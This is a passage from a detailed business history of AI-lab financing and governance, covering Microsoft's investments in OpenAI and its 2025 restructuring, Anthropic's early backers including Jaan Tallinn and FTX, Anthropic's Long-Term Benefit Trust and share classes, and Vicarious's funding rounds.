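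The round probably fell well short of the $500 million Altman had wanted. After investing $1 billion that summer, Microsoft had supplied 85% of the limited partners' capital, according to GeekWire. If that percentage counts the whole billion, the other limited partners had put in about $176 million, and Hoffman's foundation could have contributed at most about $126 million.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

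Microsoft wanted to work with OpenAI from the start. The day after the lab's launch in 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his team whether anyone had invited the company to take part, because Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. Microsoft began supplying cheap computing in 2016, but its executives grew less keen as the bills rose. Nadella testified that by 2018 the company could no longer treat the cost as marketing, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*.

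Emails released in Musk's lawsuit, many of them chosen by his lawyers, show how doubtful Microsoft's executives were. When Altman asked for computing power to train OpenAI's Dota program in August 2017, Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost made it "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google instead. In early 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics processors). Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the lab and could see no immediate breakthrough in AGI. One argument for helping was that OpenAI might otherwise "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Microsoft's cloud.

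In March 2018 Scott also wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew about the lab's commercial plans, since he could not imagine they had funded an open lab so that it could become a closed business. He later testified that he had been thinking of Hoffman, a friend who sat on Microsoft's board. He learned at the dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the new company. This must have eased that worry, though Scott said Microsoft still had a lot to check.

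By June 2019 Scott was much more worried about Google. Confino (2024) reported that he sent Nadella and Bill Gates a long email, with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", expressing his fear that Microsoft was falling badly behind in AI. According to Quartz, Scott wrote that he had at first been "highly dismissive", but "got very, very worried" once he examined the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this".

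Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. In their memo, they described Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and lacking the experience and talent to build its own programme quickly. Scott also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft how its cloud needed to develop, as Google's own AI researchers already did for Google.

Gates disagreed. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* quotes Gates as warning, "You're going to burn this billion dollars." Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

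### What $1 billion bought

Microsoft was a different kind of anchor investor from Khosla or Hoffman. It was investing several times as much as all the other partners together, so OpenAI no longer needed an anchor's name to attract many smaller investors. Microsoft could also supply the computers.

Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish the exact terms. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, calls the $1 billion a cash investment and notes that some of it might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. No reliable figures for the split between cash and cloud credits have emerged. The distinction mattered less than usual because OpenAI (2019) also announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Any cash OpenAI spent on cloud computing would therefore go back to Microsoft, although OpenAI could also use cash, unlike credits,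 to pay salaries.

Microsoft also got a commercial licence and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies". Until 2025, the terms allowed OpenAI's board to cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

Microsoft's return was also capped, though OpenAI refused to tell Kahn how high the cap was. Developments Today's *Old Emails Show a Partnership That Was Far From Inevitable* mentions a possible return of $20 billion, or 20 times the investment. Hood wrote on 14 July that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make much more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the investment.

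Under the partnership agreement, changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution all needed approval from limited partners who had supplied a majority of the capital. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it could block any of these decisions. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned less than half of the for-profit company and had not used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had announced in March that the nonprofit controlled the company. The nonprofit still controlled daily decisions, but by July it could not change the company's structure without Microsoft's approval.

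### From research to revenue

In October 2019, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019). Microsoft's money let OpenAI attempt research that donations would hardly have covered. Within six months of their 2019 deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and agreed in January 2023 to put in another $10 billion.

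When OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, it said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By 2022, the goal people inside the lab mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. She testified that Altman had described the target as important for getting Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft could influence research plans through money it had not yet paid, without needing a vote on them.

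### The board dismisses Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It did not need any investor's permission. Microsoft, which had never taken a board seat, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Hoffman had resigned from the board that March.

Investors could not overrule the directors, but Microsoft could offer OpenAI's employees somewhere else to work. By the following evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, and on Sunday night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and members of his team. Microsoft estimated that taking on the whole staff would cost about $25 billion, including the value of stakes they had not yet fully earned. Many employees had already said they would leave, so the board might have kept control of a company with hardly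 anyone in it. (Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of another lab, Inflection.)

Khosla attacked the board in an opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk", though the directors had given a different reason.

Altman returned within five days, and Nadella and Scott helped him screen candidates for the new board by text message. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and the venture investor Bing Gordon, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and others had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Even so, the directors had failed to keep Altman out, though they had used the strongest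 power the 2019 structure gave them.

### How the caps disappeared

In the blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop the 100-times cap from later becoming 1,000 times. OpenAI loosened the caps before it abolished them. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money, increasing by 20% a year from 2025. If the first investors' 100-times cap had increased at the same rate, it would have passed 1,000 times in about thirteen years.

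Newer investors wanted the limits on returns removed. Muppidi's *Who Will Own the New OpenAI, in One Chart* reports that the old structure would have kept Thrive Capital and SoftBank from making large gains. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI had agreed to repay some of them if it did not change its structure within two years. A later SoftBank investment also depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

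Microsoft's veto gave it a strong position in the talks. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation probably suited Microsoft, because its capped return was a fixed sum and so would equal a larger share of a less valuable company. The two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment then diluted to about 27%.

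The deal closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must weigh its mission alongside shareholders' interests. All shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

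The companies changed Microsoft's other rights at the same time and again in April 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* compares the two deals.

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return on its investment | Capped | Uncapped shares | Uncapped shares |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud | Only through Microsoft's cloud | Through any cloud |
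| Microsoft's licence | Did not cover AGI | Exclusive, and covered models after AGI | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
| Who could declare AGI | OpenAI's board | An independent panel had to confirm it | The clause no longer exists |

Further dilution had reduced Microsoft's stake to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake was worth about $204 billion. Microsoft also received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, more than the $20 billion return once mentioned for its first investment. Hood was right about the importance of cloud sales, although the $24.1 billion is revenue, not profit, and Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI had passed $100 billion.

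### Was the nonprofit better off?

OpenAI's main argument for the change was that it needed to raise capital and offer employees valuable shares. The Foundation also benefited, because it would have been paid last under the old structure and now owns shares that rise in value along with everyone else's.

If the old caps for investors and employees had added up to $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI had produced that much for them, and everything afterwards. On that assumption, its 26% stake leaves it better off than the caps did if the company is worth less than about $676 billion, and worse off if it is worth more. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $9.5 trillion under the caps but has $2.6 trillion with its current stake. These figures ignore dilution and a warrant that would give the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold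 over 15 years.

The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but probably much worse if it builds something as valuable as AGI might be, which is the case OpenAI created the cap for.

Critics cared even more about control. Opponents of the restructuring argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founding documents gave it an enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. After OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025, Not For Private Gain objected that directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission above everything else unless the company wrote that duty into its rules. A lawyer told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors.

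OpenAI answers that the Foundation still controls the company, because it appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI also provides for the nonprofit to keep control. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. In a September assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) credited the Foundation with some progress on its charitable work but saw early signs that it was not supervising the company closely enough on safety.

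The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

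## Anthropic, 2021–2022: a backer who feared AI, then FTX

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI and wrote most of its charter, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, partly because they thought the lab gave too little attention to safety. In 2021, the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco. An investor who feared that AI could wipe out humanity led its first funding round, and the head of FTX led the second with money he had taken from his customers.

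### A first round for research

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A to pay for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that would be steerable (people can direct them), interpretable (researchers can work out why they gave a particular answer) and robust (they keep behaving well in unfamiliar conditions). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". He planned to deploy the systems eventually, but named no product or date.

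Anthropic's founders had better evidence than DeepMind's founders had in 2010. The announcement listed the team's earlier work, including GPT-3 and research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as researchers add data and computing power. An investor who trusted those laws could expect, before anyone had trained a larger model, that it would be more capable. This reduced the scientific risk, but it also meant Anthropic would soon need much more than $124 million.

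Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. Willison (2026) found that its earliest document, from 2021, committed it to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions changed this to "the long term benefit of humanity". Unlike OpenAI's first investors, Anthropic's investors bought shares with no cap on their returns.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The announcement also names James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook), the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt. Several of these backers cared about AI safety, but the founders evidently didn't require investors to share that concern, since Schmidt had called such worries overblown at the 2015 meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Moskovitz has since said that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him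 "no personal benefit", according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

Accounts differ on the valuation. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, citing the data company PitchBook, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. If both are post-money figures, the investors got 27% of the company at the lower valuation or 20% at the higher one.

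Demis Hassabis was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to a 2026 Financial Times report citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. AI Directory's summary of the report calls him an angel investor but gives no amount or date. If the report is right, the head of Google's main AI lab personally owned part of a competitor.

### Why Tallinn led

Tallinn was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Two years later he told Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, by phone that he put the probability of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*.

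Tallinn later offered to fund safety research at OpenAI, where he met Amodei regularly, but he never gave the lab any money. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company, but CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports that he was among the first people the founders approached.

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care". This assumes that somebody will fund the lab anyway. If an investor who worries about AI buys the shares, they don't go to an indifferent one, and the lab has an owner who is less likely to push it to release products early. Tallinn also told Äripäev, according to CzechCrunch, that he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people. Profit seems to have mattered less to him. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reports that people familiar with the investment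 said he did not expect any.

He had doubts from the start. He thought a safety-focused lab was a great thing, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor could make every lab move faster.

Tallinn did not take a board seat. He wanted a director he trusted and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who had led Yudkowsky's institute and by then worked at Open Philanthropy, a charitable grant-maker. Tallinn said he was looking for a good representative of "the things that I'm worried about". But a director has legal duties to the company and its shareholders, so Muehlhauser could not have acted simply as Tallinn's delegate. Tallinn knew the limits of a board seat from DeepMind, where he had been a director with about 1% of the shares until the sale to Google.

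### Replacing money or adding to it

Whether Tallinn's money displaced anyone else's depends on what the other investors would have done without him. Suppose a lab wants to sell $124 million of shares and an investor worried about AI offers to buy $40 million of them.

| What the other investors would do | Raised without the worried investor | Raised with the worried investor | Effect of the $40 million |
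|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole $124 million | $124 million | $124 million | Replaces $40 million |
| Buy $84 million | $84 million | $124 million | Adds $40 million |
| Buy $84 million, but only if the worried investor leads | Nothing | $124 million | Adds $124 million |

The argument works only in the top row, where the lab has more offers than it needs. In the bottom row, the worried investor is an anchor, and the lab gets three times as much extra money as the investor puts in. An investor who leads a round therefore has a weaker claim to be displacing other investors' money than one who joins late and takes a share that others wanted.

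It isn't certain which row Anthropic belongs in. Tallinn's friends and colleagues say he thought a less concerned investor might have taken his place, according to *WSJ* reporting cited by ERR News. This is plausible, because the founders had worked on GPT-3 and Schmidt was willing to invest. But if CNBC's sources are right that Tallinn himself expected no profit, investors who cared only about profit may have been scarce. Without him, Anthropic would probably have raised a smaller round or taken longer over it, so his money probably replaced some funding from other investors and also helped Anthropic raise more or raise it sooner.

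Even in the top row, the indifferent investor has $40 million left to spend. If that investor puts it into another AI lab, the worried investor has changed who owns Anthropic but has also increased total investment in AI. The benefit has to come from what the worried investor does as an owner, such as proposing a cautious director.

Another benefit, Tallinn's friends say, is that he can give his returns to nonprofits working on AI safety. He invested about $60 million in Anthropic over its first two rounds, according to a Forbes estimate cited by CzechCrunch. At the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, his remaining stake of about 1.15% was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he invested. He has given about $170 million to AI safety so far, according to his own published list. At that price, a tenth of his stake would be worth more than nine times as much as he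 has given, but he can't sell any shares until a lock-up period of several months ends.

This is a better defence of the investment than displacement, but the stake is worth so much because Anthropic did well in the race that Tallinn fears. If that race ends as badly as he thinks it might, the donations won't have helped.

Displacing investors who are indifferent to AI's risks also gets harder as a lab grows. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's listing document, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026. Its first round was less than a thousandth of that. No group of worried investors could have supplied the rest, so even if Tallinn kept indifferent investors out in 2021, he only delayed their entry.

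### "Plan A failed"

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause some of their work for six months. None of the labs he had funded signed it. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained that people who were concerned in private avoided acting in public.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic said in a statement that it was helpful that people were starting to debate ways of making AI safer. Neither commented on the pause itself.

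Tallinn still thought Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other lab he had seen. He gave it credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, which it could have released much earlier. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems. An investor's influence could make one lab more careful but could not slow the others down, and he now wanted governments to limit the computing power a lab could use to train a new model.

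Tallinn hasn't become more optimistic. In a September 2026 statement, he said that "we are racing to build a technology that could end humanity". He funds AI labs and also supports independent research that doesn't contribute to the race. According to ERR News, people who work on AI safety disagree about whether to join and fund the labs or support such research instead.

### Bankman-Fried's round

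On 29 April 2022 Anthropic, which had about 40 employees, announced a $580 million Series B. The lead investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the 30-year-old chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) lists the other investors as his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, along with Jim McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

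FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried mostly owned, invested about $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Минфин's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). That implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion, roughly six to eight times the valuation at which Tallinn had invested a year earlier. If all $500 million went into the Series B, the other investors together supplied only $80 million.

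Bankman-Fried got much less control than a lead investor with that share of a round might expect. Amodei later said Anthropic had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and no board seat.

Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. He and Amodei knew some of the same people in it. In a 2026 interview from prison, he said he had cared about AI companies being responsible and that Anthropic "seemed far more committed to that than the other major companies" (HeadTopics, *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a repost of a New York Times story). His account fits what people knew of his views at the time, but he has a reason to present the investment well because he has cited it in his appeals.

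By Tallinn's standard, Bankman-Fried was an ideal investor. He worried about AI and could write a cheque more than eight times the size of Tallinn's total investment. But the founders could not tell from his interest in AI safety where his money came from.

### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the company was $8 billion short. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had spent some of the missing money on luxury property, political donations and start-ups, including Anthropic.

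Anthropic had already received the money, so FTX's collapse did not leave it short of funds, whereas Musk's unpaid pledge had hurt OpenAI. But it lost a backer who might have funded its next round. Three weeks after FTX's crisis, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made many more investors want a stake in an AI company.

John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took over FTX, had to sell its assets to repay customers. In February 2024, a court allowed him to sell the Anthropic shares, a stake that later funding rounds had diluted to about 7.8%. He sold about 29.5 million shares for $884 million in March and about 15 million for just over $450 million in May and June. Both sales were at about $30 a share, and together they raised $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

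The buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and the investment firm G Squared. Dagens PS' *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder* also lists funds that Fidelity manages and a fund linked to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the state of Abu Dhabi.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Published valuations of FTX's old stake imply about 445 million shares, ten times the number Ray sold, so Anthropic must have split each share into ten since he sold them. The table uses prices adjusted for that split.

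| Event | Price per share | Value of FTX's shares |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's purchase, 2021–2022 | About $1.12 | $500 million |
| Sale by the bankrupt estate, 2024 | About $3 | $1.34 billion |
| Price set for the listing | $83 | About $37 billion |
| First trade | $111.50 | $49.7 billion |
| Close of the first day | $97.17 | $43.3 billion |

Further dilution doesn't reduce these figures, because it shrinks an owner's percentage rather than the number of shares. But an estate selling 445 million shares at once would have pushed the price down, and it might have had to wait for a lock-up to end. The share price also fell in the days after the first close.

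Some customers had asked Ray to keep the Anthropic shares. Sunil Kavuri, who testified at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, said he had foreseen that the stake would become one of FTX's most valuable assets. But Ray's job was to get customers their money back, and keeping the shares would have put that money at risk again. The repayment plan offered most customers at least 118% of what FTX had owed them in dollars on the day it failed, so they missed the later rise in both cryptocurrencies and Anthropic.

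Bankman-Fried argues that the stake proves FTX could have repaid everyone with more time. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in June 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it.

The sale also shows a weakness in Tallinn's plan to fill a lab's early rounds with people who care about safety, since those people may not keep their shares. In 2022 the largest outside investor said he worried about AI. Two years later his shares belonged to trading firms, asset managers and a state-linked fund, which presumably wanted a return.

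### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders have tried to protect its mission regardless of who owns the shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The stock pays no dividends, and the trustees cannot sell it. The Trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company.

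The Trust gained this power in stages. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation set the final stage for May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year. But as Kingston, a business ethics professor, points out, the Trust's appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board may have been slow to make its formal determination, or the trustees may have been slow to fill a seat they already controlled.

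Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even if it had chosen three of the five directors. It would have to persuade those directors to do it, or replace them with others who would.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could. Hadfield seems right about the formal powers, since a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive no matter who elected them. Israel had a point about the directors' duties, because Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests and OpenAI's directors did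 not have to.

The Trust's chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining, and Anthropic later added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They are experienced, but thezvi's judgement that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" seems fair. Trustees who can't judge whether a new model is dangerous have to rely on people who can, many of whom work for Anthropic.

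### Google's and Amazon's money

Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023, within months of FTX's collapse. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, with up to $20 billion more to come. Google invested $2 billion in 2023, later added $10 billion, and promised up to $30 billion more.

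Anthropic kept Amazon and Google from gaining control through this money in two ways. It took much of the money as convertible notes, which carry no voting rights until they turn into shares. It also gave both companies non-voting stock. At the listing, the shares from their converted notes became Class N, which carries no general voting rights. If Amazon or Google sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they become ordinary voting shares.

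The contracts also limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%. Amazon's stake is above its limit, presumably because the contract counts shares differently. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would have 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but that it "has elected not to waive" the limit.

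The investment was still a good deal. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when Amazon and Google bought them. The listing price of $83 was about 40 times the lower conversion price and 16 times the higher one.

Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's over the next several years, whether or not it uses all the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The Amazon contract is worth more than eight times the $13 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

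A company that depends on a supplier for its computers has to listen to that supplier, whether or not the supplier has votes. In 2024, TIME raised the concern that Anthropic's structure might not withstand this kind of pressure. Having two rival suppliers helps, and Anthropic also has a $31 billion contract with Microsoft. OpenAI had no such choice in 2019, when Microsoft was both its main investor and its only cloud provider.

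### Five kinds of share

The documents Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026 describe five classes of stock. The descriptions below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
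| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited special matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class F is a single share. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, so four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the vote. The seven also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million for each founder, including some stock options. That adds up to 1.7 billion, or roughly 13% of the company if Amazon's reported percentage is a good guide to the total. An investor in 2021 could have bought a larger stake than that and negotiated its terms, but by 2026 no outsider could buy control of the company.

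The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the filing's warning that the LLC structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors still bought the shares, and Anthropic raised over $100 billion.

The Trust's majority on the board is weaker than it sounds. According to an Associated Press story reposted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors by itself and other shareholders elect three, which in practice gives the founders the deciding vote. The Trust nominates a seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The committee will include Daniela Amodei, and the founders are expected to control it. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, each could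 count on three votes, and the seventh would belong to someone both had accepted.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics of the Trust have worried most about the rules for changing its powers. For years Anthropic published few details, so outsiders could not tell how many shareholders it would take to abolish the Trust. Some feared that Amazon and Google would eventually own enough shares to do it.

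According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, until November 2025 shareholders with 75% of the voting power could amend the provisions on the Trust. A second route relied on majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. The 75% excluded non-voting preferred shares and the Trust's own stock, so Amazon and Google could not have used non-voting shares to reach the threshold, and the trustees could not have blocked a change. Fortune (2026) calls an investor supermajority's power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

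Under the 2026 structure, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, according to thezvi. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged more therefore have more votes, and they may care less about the share price. But they still work for the founders, and their chosen charities will get more if the shares rise.

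Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The Trust has not yet publicly forced Anthropic to give up something profitable, so nobody knows how the founders would respond if it tried.

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share and the employees' special votes will disappear. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider would need longer to take over the board. The Trust will be most powerful then, but Anthropic expects to make its most important decisions much sooner.

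Until then, employees are best placed to defeat the Trust. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023, but they had to threaten to resign to bring back their chief executive. Anthropic's employees could win a vote by siding with the founders.

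## Vicarious and Inflection: famous backers, different endings

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all became leading labs, so their histories alone can't show how much an ambitious mission and famous investors help. Vicarious and Inflection had both but were less successful. D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010. It spent twelve years working on software modelled on the brain, then sold its business to Alphabet. Inflection raised $1.5 billion in about its first fifteen months, and nine months later Microsoft hired nearly all its staff.

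### Another lab modelled on the brain

Phoenix had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, which backed DeepMind the year he started Vicarious. George had co-founded Numenta, a company that drew on theories of the brain. Like DeepMind's founders, the two thought the brain could show them how to build a general intelligence. They wanted to recreate the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, movement, language and mathematics, and started with sight.

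In August 2012 George said commercial products were still several years away, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in the forum post *[LINK] Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*. After a later round, Live Science's *Facebook, SpaceX CEOs Invest in Artificial Intelligence Company* noted that the full goal could take decades. Phoenix told TechCrunch that he was lucky to have found investors who shared his wish to "help humanity thrive", because most investors didn't talk that way.

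His lead investor, Good Ventures, used almost the same words. It led a $15 million Series A that August and planned to donate all its earnings to a foundation whose mission was "to help humanity thrive" (Good Ventures, 2012). Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who had set up the firm, joined Vicarious's board. He expected even the technologies Vicarious created on the way to AI to be immensely useful. Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation, said it was essential that "the right people" bring the technology into the world. Jaan Tallinn later had a similar concern about who owned Anthropic.

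| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Not announced | Founders Fund | Moskovitz, Joe Lonsdale, Adam D'Angelo |
| August 2012 | $15 million | Good Ventures | Founders Fund, Open Field Capital |
| March 2014 | $40 million | Formation 8 | Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Vinod Khosla, Peter Thiel |
| July 2017 | $50 million | Khosla Ventures | Not announced |

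The sources for the lead investors are The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012), VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014) and the company's own website. Seedtable's *Vicarious* gives the 2017 date. The three rounds with known amounts add up to $105 million. Vicarious put its total at over $250 million, so more than half the money came from other rounds. It also named Jeff Bezos, Marc Benioff and Samsung as investors.

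After the first round, every lead investor in the table had already backed Vicarious or had close ties to someone who had. Moskovitz had joined the 2011 round, as had Lonsdale, whose firm Formation 8 led in 2014. Khosla had invested in 2014 before leading a round. DeepMind did not get the same loyalty from Founders Fund, which refused to lead its third round. Vicarious was also in the Bay Area, where Thiel had wanted DeepMind to move.

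The 2014 round came eight weeks after Google bought DeepMind. Zuckerberg had tried to buy DeepMind and Musk had tried to stop Google from buying it, so Vicarious may have appealed to both as the closest alternative still available. Their reasons are uncertain. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Facebook told The Wall Street Journal only that Zuckerberg's investment was personal, and that Musk declined to comment.

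### From puzzles to warehouse robots

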